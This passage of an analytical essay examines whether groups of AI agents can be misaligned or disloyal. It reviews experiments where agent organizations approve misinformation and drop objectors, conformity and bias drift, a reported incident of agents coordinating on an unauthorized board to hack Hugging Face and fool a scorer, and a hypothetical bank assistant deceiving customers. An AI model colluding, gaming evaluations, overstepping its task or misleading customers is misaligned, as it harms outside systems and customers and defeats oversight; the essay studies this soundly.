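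Groups also behaved worse because agents that noticed a problem often failed to correct the others. When consulting agents objected by email, colleagues ignored them and then left them off later emails. The coding agents tended to defer to one another. In one run of the news task, a coding agent devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

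This looks like a failure of coordination. The researchers had written the business goal into the task, and the single agents had it too. The organizations lost a limit on how to pursue it. The researchers tried 90 consulting organizations of 3 to 16 agents, some with hierarchies and some without, and found that the gap did not depend strongly on structure. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics did affect the ethics score, which suggests that the members' dispositions explain more than any goal of the group. The exclusion of objectors most resembles group agency, because the organization reached a result that some of its members had rejected. But no procedure required the exclusion, and the agents that dropped the objectors were just doing their tasks.

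Whether the members were aligned depends on which instance is judged and in what setting. Opus 4.1 behaved fairly well when one instance handled the whole job. In the group, the instance that approved the misinformation strategy did not behave well in its role, so part of the group's fault was also that member's fault. But an intern that looked up competitors' prices for a harmful proposal had done nothing wrong. The group's conduct came entirely from what its members did and how they were connected, but testing one instance alone didn't predict it.

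The gap also varied widely by model. Sonnet 4, another Claude model, showed similarly large gaps, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed differences in only some scenarios. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even alone, which left less room for a group to do worse. GPT-5-mini's organizations were much less effective than single agents because they struggled with instructions such as the format for emails. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in consulting and sepsis treatment. These experiments support the claim that groups can behave worse than their members, but they don't establish how often groups of newer models do.

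### Conforming to the majority

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied how agents influence each other when they don't divide up work. Each group had 50 agents running the same model and two opposed opinions to choose between, such as support for renewable energy and for fossil fuels. At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it which opinion each of the others supported and asked it to choose one. The agents exchanged no reasons and had no memory, even of their own previous choice.

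The state of such a group is a number m, the supporters of the first opinion minus the supporters of the second, divided by the size of the group. It is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 or −1 when everyone agrees. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability P that an agent chose the first opinion nearly always followed one formula:

P = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the agents follow the majority, and h measures the model's own bias towards the first opinion.

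Suppose β is 2 and h, the model's bias towards the first opinion, is 0.1. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses the first opinion about 60 per cent of the time. If 45 of the 50 agents support the second opinion, that falls to about 6 per cent. This is less than the 10 per cent of the group who currently support the first opinion, so its support shrinks until about 48 agents hold the second opinion, despite the model's bias against it. If h is 0.5 instead, with the same 45 agents against it, an agent chooses the first opinion about 23 per cent of the time. This is more than 10 per cent, so support for the first opinion grows until nearly everyone holds it.

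De Marzo and colleagues derived the boundary between these outcomes. A group can get stuck on the opinion it is biased against only if β is greater than 1 and the size of the bias is below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 the limit is about 0.27.

Google's Gemma 3 27B shows both outcomes. Starting from an even split between gender self-identification and biological sex classification, its groups always moved towards self-identification. When about 45 of the 50 agents started with biological sex classification, almost every group stayed with it. On energy, however, its groups returned to renewables from every starting point. Groups of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, didn't get stuck on the gender question either. By the formula, Gemma 3 27B groups could get stuck on more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60 per cent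 for a small version of Gemini and 30 per cent for GPT-5-mini, both running with little or no reasoning.

Temporary pressure could also have a lasting effect. The researchers added 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to a Gemma group of 50 and later removed them. On the gender question, the group changed sides and did not change back. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

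De Marzo and colleagues use "misalignment" in their paper's title in an unusual sense. They call a group misaligned when it settles on a position opposed to the one its agents would otherwise reach, regardless of what anyone intended. One of their pairs is cats and dogs, and a group that drifts from one to the other has not failed anyone. If a model's default opinion were harmful, a group that abandoned it would also count as misaligned. An alignment verdict based on this experiment therefore needs a further claim about which opinion the developers or users wanted.

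The group here drifts statistically to a predictable opinion and stays there, but it is not an agent with its own goal. It does preserve an effect of past pressure that no member remembers, much as a magnet, whose physics gave De Marzo and colleagues their formula, can stay magnetized after the magnetic field is removed. However, the group doesn't defend its opinion, make plans based on it or act on it in any other way, so it doesn't meet List's condition that an agent act on its beliefs and goals.

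### Small groups and large ones

Agents can also reach consensus without seeing the whole group. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain points if they pick the same word and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last few encounters. Nothing rewards agreement across the whole group, but the groups nearly always reached it. The researchers tested four models with eleven pairs of words likely to reveal social biases. They measured how likely each model was to pick each word given every possible memory, and used these probabilities to simulate the groups. For groups of 24, they ran 1,000 simulations of each case.

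Some groups exaggerated the preference their members started with, and others developed a preference although their members started out neutral. Llama agents initially leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The four models had almost the same initial tendencies between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

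Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won about 63 per cent of the time in the smallest groups shown, and 72, 98 and 100 per cent as the groups grew. A few chance meetings early on can establish either word in a small group, but in a large one these chance effects cancel out and a slight tendency in how the agents respond to one another decides the result. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A developer who tested 24 agents could therefore get mixed results, then find that a deployment of thousands always chose the same word.

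This is statistical drift too. The agents didn't fail to coordinate, since the game rewarded agreement. There is also no sign of a separate group goal, because Flint and colleagues calculated every outcome from the members' own probabilities. The agents' first choice, made with no memory of other encounters, was misleading. If the developer wanted an even-handed system, a group that always picks the same word is not one, even if each member starts out neutral. That is a fair verdict on the behaviour of the group as a whole, but it implies nothing about the group's motives.

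### Does alignment add up?

Großmann uses the studies of consultants and conformity to argue that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned members need not be aligned. He also cites an experiment in which agents with a shared objective began to pursue conflicting goals once they could talk privately, though they did not always act on their collusive talk. In another experiment, changing the order in which agents interacted substantially altered the group's decision, even with the same models and instructions. Großmann argues that if developers deploy a group because each member passed its tests, the assurance from those tests must still hold when the members interact, which it does not if the group needs its own test.

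He concedes that these studies use different notions of alignment and that none of them establishes that the members were perfectly aligned before they interacted. A developer could take this as a defence of testing members one at a time. She could argue that a perfectly aligned reviewer would have objected to the misinformation strategy, so perhaps the group failed only because its members weren't good enough. The results for Opus 4.5 in consulting and sepsis treatment give her some support. The news task doesn't, because Opus 4.5 improved the ethics scores of single agents and organizations by the same amount, 0.213, so the gap between them didn't change.

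Even if every member is perfect, the group might still do harm, because the harm may lie in a combination of actions that no member can see. Suppose the bank asks one instance to list customers who rarely check their statements, so that it can send them reminders. It asks another to design a fee that customers can avoid by replying to a notice on their statement. A third instance, which knows nothing about either request, gets the list and the fee and charges the fee to the customers on the list. The system now charges people for not checking their statements, though no instance intended this or had the information to notice it.

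Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) describe a different difficulty in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*. In their example, agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics company have to deliver medical aid together after an earthquake. Each government may put its own citizens first, while the company prefers the cheapest routes. Every agent could serve its own principal faithfully and the group could still leave out the people who need help most. So to judge the group, someone has to decide whom it should serve.

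Großmann's warning against treating a bad outcome as proof of misalignment applies to these examples too. If the bank's three instances combined in this way once, by accident, the system would have done harm without being misaligned. But if the bank had decided beforehand that its assistant must not profit from customers' inattention, and the system would keep charging inattentive customers, it would have a misaligned tendency as a whole. One could find that tendency by testing the whole system, but not by questioning the instances.

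### Who attacked Hugging Face?

Researchers put the agents in the experiments together, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 formed a group on their own, during a test of hacking skills in which they were meant to work separately. METR and OpenAI published accounts on 26 August. METR's two investigators worked with a scientist from the research organization Redwood Research.

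In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes the attack to several parties in turn. It first says that "OpenAI models" compromised other systems, later describes "agents", a "swarm" and an "amorphous collective", and then asks why "the model" misbehaved. OpenAI also accepts part of the blame. It had not applied the safeguards it uses for its public products to these tests, and an internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorized message board in late May. Axios is blunter in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), reporting that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

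Judging the agents individually requires knowing how many took part. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. METR estimates that roughly 1,200 of them used the message board and that about 700 of those joined the attack. Of the 533 that were active on the board as the attack accelerated, more than 90 per cent quickly joined. So about 500 users of the board stayed out, but apparently no more than about 50 of them were active on it at that stage. We don't know what the thousands of agents that never found the board would have done if they had.

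Some agents refused. One wrote in its reasoning that what the others were doing was "clearly unethical" and that it would not take part. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* asked for the name of an agent that refused, so that people could honour it. Another agent first reasoned that it should do no unauthorized harm to outside systems, but went ahead after a different agent sent it a "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Like the reviewer in the news task, it gave way to a colleague. OpenAI now plans training that is meant to teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions.

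One reason to blame a model is that about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the same unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that unauthorized communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and thinks the habit spread from training in which agents were supposed to cooperate. But the model's weights were not the whole cause. When OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure in the same test, it found that the rate could be more than a hundred times lower with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

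The collective is a more serious candidate for group agency here than in any of the experiments. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they shared the aim of finding a general way to fool the automated scorer. They also shared the false belief that the scorer would read the records of their work to see how they had got their answers. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. It had taken over the project from an agent with the same task, which passed on its notes, so the plan outlasted the instance that began it. A plan should survive that kind of change if the system has a lasting aim of its own. Agents also developed rules for pausing work, vetoing proposals and deciding who controlled shared resources.

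These rules often failed. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, and some agents ignored requests to pause. Around 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once, including the attack's most important coordinators, so nobody can tell whether the group would have replaced them. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, and warns that its summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. On this evidence, the agents were more organized than List's strikers, and for a few days some of them pursued a project that belonged to the group. It is much less clear that all 700 were one agent, because many joined by abandoning other work when they saw the attack succeeding, and the group had no settled procedure for deciding what to do as a whole.

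Accounts of the motive have changed. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test, and that OpenAI had found no malicious intent. A month later, METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. In August, OpenAI still described looking up solutions as a primary driver, but added that most agents already had the correct answer and kept going because they thought that would not be enough. The two August accounts are compatible if the agents began searching for one reason and continued for another. Neither describes any hostility to Hugging Face. The effort was also pointless, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents got their answers.

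The agents' reasons for joining differed from the purpose of the attack. METR found that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the shared research to be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One hesitated, then agreed after another agent told it that its own run had little left to lose and that the result would "save hundreds". By Kleinig's test of conduct, this looks a little like loyalty, though the sacrifice was small and the loyalty was to other agents rather than to OpenAI.

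## Whether the corporate precedent justifies alignment verdicts

Philosophers have had trouble defending words like "loyal" and "disloyal" even when they describe companies. We use the same words about machines if we say that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were loyal to one another, or that their group was disloyal to OpenAI. List thinks much of the defence for companies also works for AI systems. If he is right, companies set a precedent for judging AI systems as wholes. But his argument is about who is responsible for a harm, and an alignment verdict may require less than responsibility.

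### Agents on social hardware

List regards a company as a special kind of AI system. Its beliefs and goals run on social hardware, with employees and procedures in place of a robot's chips. On this view, we already hold one sort of artificial intelligence responsible whenever we blame a company.

Electronic systems could leave the same kind of gap in responsibility as the ferry company's acquittal. The developers, owners and regulators of a self-driving car might all have taken care, and the car might still do something for which we would blame a human driver. As with the stampede, List does not conclude from the gap that the car is responsible. To be responsible, the car would first have to meet the conditions he sets for companies. In 2021 he did not think existing systems met them, but he saw nothing in electronic hardware that would prevent later systems from meeting them.

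List rejects the objection that the people who design, own and run these systems must bear all the responsibility, arguing that designers merely cause what a system does. He compares them to parents, who shape a child but don't normally answer for what the child does as an adult. A firm's decisions, by contrast, consist of what its members do under its rules, so List and Pettit needed a theorem to show that the firm's views can still differ from its members' views. No such theorem is needed for a robot and its engineer, because her present opinions don't settle what a robot she built last year does now.

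A multi-instance system involves both relationships. Its developers resemble parents, but its instances resemble directors, because the system's conduct consists of what the instances do and what the software does with their output. So the theorem applies to the instances, as it did when three of them voted on Ahmed's refund. List mostly discusses single machines, such as cars and drones, where this question doesn't arise.

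List thinks governments should license powerful organizations only if they are fit to be held responsible. He proposes a similar rule for AI, under which regulators would let people use autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems or their legal representatives are fit to be held responsible. The representatives are a backup for systems that can't make moral judgements. The owners or operators of those systems would be liable for any harm even if they weren't at fault, as food companies sometimes are, and might have to hold assets or insurance. List wants to prevent people from handing risky decisions to a machine and then pleading that "the algorithm did it".

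### Who would pay

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List, objects that moral competence is too strict a requirement. A program might diagnose illnesses better than doctors do but be unable to tell right from wrong. Regulators could monitor its results and take it off the market if they became dangerous, so it seems perverse to ban it for lacking a conscience. The comment also says that AI capable of any reasoning is largely conceptual, which is out of date. At least one agent that knew of the Hugging Face attack reasoned that it was unethical and refused to take part.

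The objection to the backup is more serious. List turned to the responsibility of machines because careful people shouldn't have to answer for more than they did, but making a careful owner liable for everything the machine does seems to repeat that unfairness. Company directors at least agreed to a role that carries liability, and a company's members make up the company they answer for. An AI system has no such members, and no one controls a medical program that keeps learning after its sale the way a board controls a company, because its programmers lose contact with it and a hospital can't follow every change. The comment suggests no-fault insurance, which would compensate patients without blaming anyone.

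This is persuasive for the hospital but not for the bank. A bank that puts an assistant in its own app writes the assistant's instructions, profits from what it sells and can switch it off. The comment accepts that people who have agreed to answer for a company might also answer for its AI systems, but considers this ordinary corporate responsibility rather than a new kind. That is true, but it need not bother a customer. She might object more to the insurance, because if she suspects that someone misled her on purpose, a payment covers her loss without telling her whether she was right.

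### Three doubts about responsible machines

Hakli and Mäkelä deny that robots or collectives are morally responsible, so they reject both the corporate precedent and its extension to AI. Their argument about engineered values applies more strongly to AI models than to companies. Developers choose the values they want, test the result and retrain the model if they don't like it, and an instance, unlike a company's board, has no procedure for revising what others built into it. But this argument is about blame. If a developer trained a model to overcharge customers, that history might excuse the model but wouldn't make it better aligned.

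The political theorist Toni Erskine has long argued that states and other institutions can be moral agents. In 2024 she wrote that existing AI systems are not, because they cannot reflect on their own aims in the way moral agency requires. She also warned that people who treat machines as responsible may feel less responsible themselves. List says that legal personhood for AI would excuse owners no more than a company's legal personhood excuses its directors. That is a sensible rule for a court, but Erskine's worry is about how people behave. Managers who blamed the assistant might not look closely at the instructions they had given it.

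Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, applies List and Pettit's conditions to language models and finds control a weak point. A model may write that one action is better than another without being able to take either. It does control the text it produces, but on that basis it could be responsible only for individual texts, not for wider patterns of harm. Dai also doubts that anyone could hold a model to account, since it is unclear what would count as a penalty.

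The first of these points is weaker now that agents run code, send emails and pay refunds, and so control more than text. The point about patterns is stronger, and it gives us a reason to look beyond the single instance. No instance controls how ten thousand customers fare, but a system with shared memory might, if a note that customers were losing money changed what later instances recommended.

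### Members who can see that a complaint is just

One objection is that companies are open to reasons only through their members. List replied that only the company as a whole has to be open to them. An AI system has no human members, but he says that something else might make it open to reasons. This shows only that such a system is possible.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2024) gives an account of control that could help to identify which mental state controls an action. A mental state controls an action if the agent would not have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. For example, an instance may write that a fee is unfair and then refund it. An investigator could test whether the instance still gives the refund when the fee is fair but the customer's letter is just as angry, and when the fee is unfair but the letter is polite. If the instance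 gives refunds only when the letter is angry, whether or not the fee is fair, the moral judgement made no difference. If it gives them only when the fee is unfair, whatever the letter's tone, she has some evidence that the judgement did make a difference, and she could gather more by editing the judgement itself before the instance decides.

List also reports the objection that a language model may answer different users inconsistently, which makes it doubtful that the model has stable beliefs. People are inconsistent too, and a clerk who is kinder to polite customers is still a moral agent. But the clerk can usually recognize the inconsistency when a colleague points it out, and try to correct it the next day. An instance of a model may do so for the rest of a conversation, but the next instance won't unless something carries the correction over.

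The bank could avoid the problem by employing a person to hear complaints. That would be good practice, but the thing that responds to reasons would then be a group of people and machines working under the bank's rules, and that group would be hard to distinguish from the bank.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

In *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?*, Fricker (2009) imagines a debating society whose members are all prejudiced, but in opposite directions, so that its debates as a whole are neutral. Copies of one model are unlikely to balance out in this way, because their prejudices will tend to point in the same direction.

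Shared errors weaken checks as well as votes. Suppose that one instance recommends the wrong account to 200 customers in every 1,000, and that a checker catches four out of five wrong recommendations. If the checker's failures are independent of the first instance's, 40 customers get bad advice. But if the checker is a copy, it may miss half the mistakes for the same reason the first instance made them. Those 100 get through, along with 20 of the other 100, so 120 customers get bad advice. More copies as checkers would reduce the 20 but not the 100.

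Companies have a milder form of this problem. They recruit people with similar training who want to please the same boss, and auditors miss what everyone in a trade takes for granted. The bank could also use a different developer's model as the checker, so the difference is one of degree. This difference matters mostly for loyalty, because a company often behaves well because one person refuses to go along, and a system of copies is less likely to contain a dissenter. We can still judge the system as a whole. If every copy steers customers the same way, it is fair to say that the system steers them, although the common cause of their behavior is not evidence that they share a goal.

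### Whose promise?

If the assistant tells Ahmed that it will find the best account for her, it is unclear who has committed to what.

Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, analyses cases in which one agent acts for another, the principal. When a landlord sells a house through an estate agent, the estate agent carries out the sale, but the landlord is its author. By authorizing the estate agent, the landlord transfers a power to act, and he is the author only of what the estate agent does within the limits of that power. Both parties must be agents and must accept their roles.

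If this applies to the assistant, and the bank authorized it to advise customers on savings, the promise to Ahmed is the bank's. If the assistant promised her free banking for life, it probably went beyond its power, and the promise would not automatically be the bank's. Perhaps the assistant isn't an agent at all and is more like a leaflet than an estate agent, in which case the bank makes its promises, just as it makes those printed in the leaflets it hands out. The developer may also have made a promise, for instance by advertising that its model always acts in users' interests, but none of these promises is the assistant's.

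A company also makes promises through other people, such as a manager who signs a letter, so speaking through others can't be what matters. But a company can authorize people to speak for it, while the assistant gets its own powers from the bank. A human adviser may be a better comparison. He makes the bank's promises, but by taking the job he also acquires duties to customers, who can accuse both him and the bank of disloyalty. An instance, by contrast, finds its role in its instructions. It is hard to say whether it accepts that role, but an instance that sometimes refuses improper roles, as some of the agents did in July, comes closer to accepting the ones it takes on.

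### Assets and a name that lasts

A court can fine a company or order it to compensate someone it wronged ten years ago. AI instances usually own nothing and may be gone within the hour. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for repairing damage they caused. Critics thought manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility. According to the comment on List, unless AI systems become legal persons, their developers will most likely hold the compensation funds, and the responsibility will again be corporate. The A-corps that Arbel and colleagues proposed are one way around this, since the legal person would outlast the individual instances.

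Assets matter for compensation and deterrence, but not for whether a betrayal occurred. A friend with no money can betray you, and so can one who dies the next day. How long an agent lasts matters more, because on Kleinig's account loyalty means persisting in an attachment. An instance that exists for one conversation can be loyal only during that conversation, while a system whose memory and rules outlast its instances can be loyal for longer. List supports fitting AI systems with an "ethical black box", proposed by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, which would record a system's internal states much as a flight recorder does for an aircraft. For a multi-instance system, this record would serve some of the same purposes as a company's minutes, and it would be harder to make flattering afterwards.

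### How much alignment asks

Fricker thinks that some virtues, such as kindness, depend mainly on motive and others, such as vigilance, on performance. If four soldiers on night watch each look in a different direction and reliably notice the enemy, they are a vigilant watch, even if they do this only because the army trained them to. People who judge alignment by conduct think of it as like vigilance, while those who judge it by motives think of it as more like kindness.

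If alignment only requires the system's conduct to fit, it doesn't matter whether the instances have a conscience, think alike, make promises or own anything. If it requires the system's goals to fit, the system must be an intentional agent, but it need not be a moral agent or be able to make a promise. A robot that sets cylinders upright when the person it works for wants them lying down has the wrong goal, but it has not been disloyal.

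So the four differences between companies and AI systems matter much more to a charge of disloyalty than to a charge of misalignment. But a charge of misalignment requires more in one respect, because it implies that the system has a lasting tendency, whereas a person who has been loyal for thirty years can betray a friend once, out of weakness.

Anyone making either charge also has to say whom the system fails, since an assistant that sells customers bad accounts because the bank told it to is aligned with the bank's goals but not the customers'.

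### The savings assistant

In a new version of the bank's app, four instances answer customers who ask where to put their savings. One interviews the customer, one picks an account, one writes the recommendation and one checks it. They share a memory of what earlier customers accepted. The bank earns 4.5 per cent a year on deposits and offers four otherwise identical accounts.

| Account | Customer's interest | Bank's margin | Customers who accept it if recommended |
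|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | 4.0% | 0.5% | 30% |
| Simple | 3.2% | 1.3% | 45% |
| Bonus | 2.7% | 1.8% | 35% |
| Easy | 2.5% | 2.0% | 50% |

The system recommends Easy to most people. A customer with $10,000 in Easy earns $150 a year less than she would with Plus. By the test of conduct, the system is misaligned with its customers. A newspaper says that the assistant betrays them. That claim might mean any of four things.

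#### The whole system is disloyal

This requires a goal that belongs to the system and conflicts with the customers' interests. An investigator could test for one by withdrawing the Easy account. A system pursuing the bank's profit should move to Bonus, which has the next highest margin and would bring in about $63 a year for each recommendation to a customer with $10,000, against $58.50 for Simple. A system that has only learned which accounts customers accept should move to Simple. She could also replace the instances one by one and see whether the new ones adopt the plan and defend it against changes.

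These results would support calling the system as a whole misaligned because of its motives. Calling it disloyal also requires evidence of a commitment. For example, the shared memory might contain a promise to put customers first, which instances cite when someone complains but the system sets aside whenever the profit margin is high enough. Without evidence like that, the newspaper should call the system misaligned rather than disloyal.

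#### Some of the instances are disloyal

The instance that picks the account might write in its private reasoning that Plus is better, then tell the writer that Easy pays the most. The writer and the checker believe it. If an investigator replaces the first instance with a different model, the steering should stop, while replacing the writer should change nothing. The replacement has to be a different model because a fresh copy would probably do the same as the old one. If every copy lies in that role, whatever its instructions, the fault is probably in the weights, and it makes little sense to blame the instance that answered Ahmed. Her complaint is then about the model, or about the developer that trained it.

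A company that dismisses a dishonest employee protects the customers he would have served, but ending a dishonest instance protects nobody, because the instance was about to end anyway and the next one will be like it.

#### The bank is disloyal

The bank's hidden instructions might tell the assistant to favour Easy, or the product list it supplies might leave out the interest rates. In the second case, the instances could all be doing their honest best. The investigator would delete the instruction or complete the list and check whether the steering stops. She would also want the bank's records, especially of what it did after the first complaints, which was the crucial question about Wells Fargo.

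This verdict fits Stout's definition most easily, because the bank made the promise, customers relied on it, and advice on savings calls for loyalty. It does not excuse the instances. An instance that knew Plus was better and hid this on instructions is in much the same position as a bank employee who opened false accounts to meet a target. For List, the bank shares responsibility because it designed and authorized the arrangement. The developer might also share responsibility if it knew that banks were using its model in this way.

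#### The arrangement is bad, though no agent is disloyal

The bank may have given no such instruction, and every instance may be honest. The interviewer notes that a customer wants something easy. The memory ranks accounts by how often customers accept them, and the picker takes a high rank as a sign that an account suits people. The writer explains the chosen account clearly, and the checker confirms that the explanation has no errors. If the steering stops when the investigator instead ranks the accounts by what customers earned after a year, then the original ranking rule caused it.

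Fricker would not call the rule itself vicious. She argues that structures have no will and deserve no blame, so an institution has virtues and vices only together with the people who carry out its procedures. A child protection service with no way of passing on cases when a social worker falls ill may look negligent, but on her view the structure alone is not. When a trait emerges from a group as if by an invisible hand, as neutrality does in the debating society, she calls it a "shadow version" of a virtue or vice, which deserves no praise or blame. The savings system's bias would be a shadow version of disloyalty.

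In *On corrupt institutions*, Mitchell (2024) is more willing to condemn a set of rules. He holds that an institution is corrupt when private gain improperly sustains its rules, whatever their original purpose. For example, a watchdog's rules might survive because they protect its officials' shady dealings, even if many of the officials follow them innocently. Bad rules that survive through negligence or disorder do not make an institution corrupt in his sense.

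On this account, the investigator has to ask why the ranking is still in use. If managers whose bonuses depend on Easy know what the ranking does and protect it, the arrangement is corrupt, although the managers are the disloyal ones, not the instances. If nobody has looked at the ranking since the launch, the arrangement is only badly designed. Mitchell tests whether an official follows a corrupt rule innocently by asking whether she would also have followed an honest one. An investigator can usually only guess the answer for a person, but can test it for instances by swapping in the honest ranking and running the same conversations again.

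Others draw the line differently from Mitchell. Dennis Thompson, whose work on the US Congress started much of this debate, thinks institutional corruption needs no corrupt motive. A legitimate gain and a legitimate service are enough if they combine in a way that tends to damage the institution. Emanuela Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti think some member must have acted corruptly. On a view like Thompson's, the neglected ranking might count as corruption, because the bank gains from a service customers gladly accept while its advice gets worse. Mitchell would reply that this degrades the institution without making it corrupt.

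Dai's approach avoids the dispute by judging an AI system against the standards of the job it does, much as we hold a doctor to professional standards without deciding whether she is a good person. An adviser who regularly recommends a 2.5 per cent rate to people who could have had 4 per cent on the same terms fails the standard for financial advice, and a regulator can act on that without deciding whether anyone was disloyal.

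The answer can also change. Once someone sends the bank these figures, the ranking is no longer an oversight. If the bank then keeps it because Easy is profitable, it is using its customers' reliance on its advice against them, and the newspaper can accuse it of betrayal.
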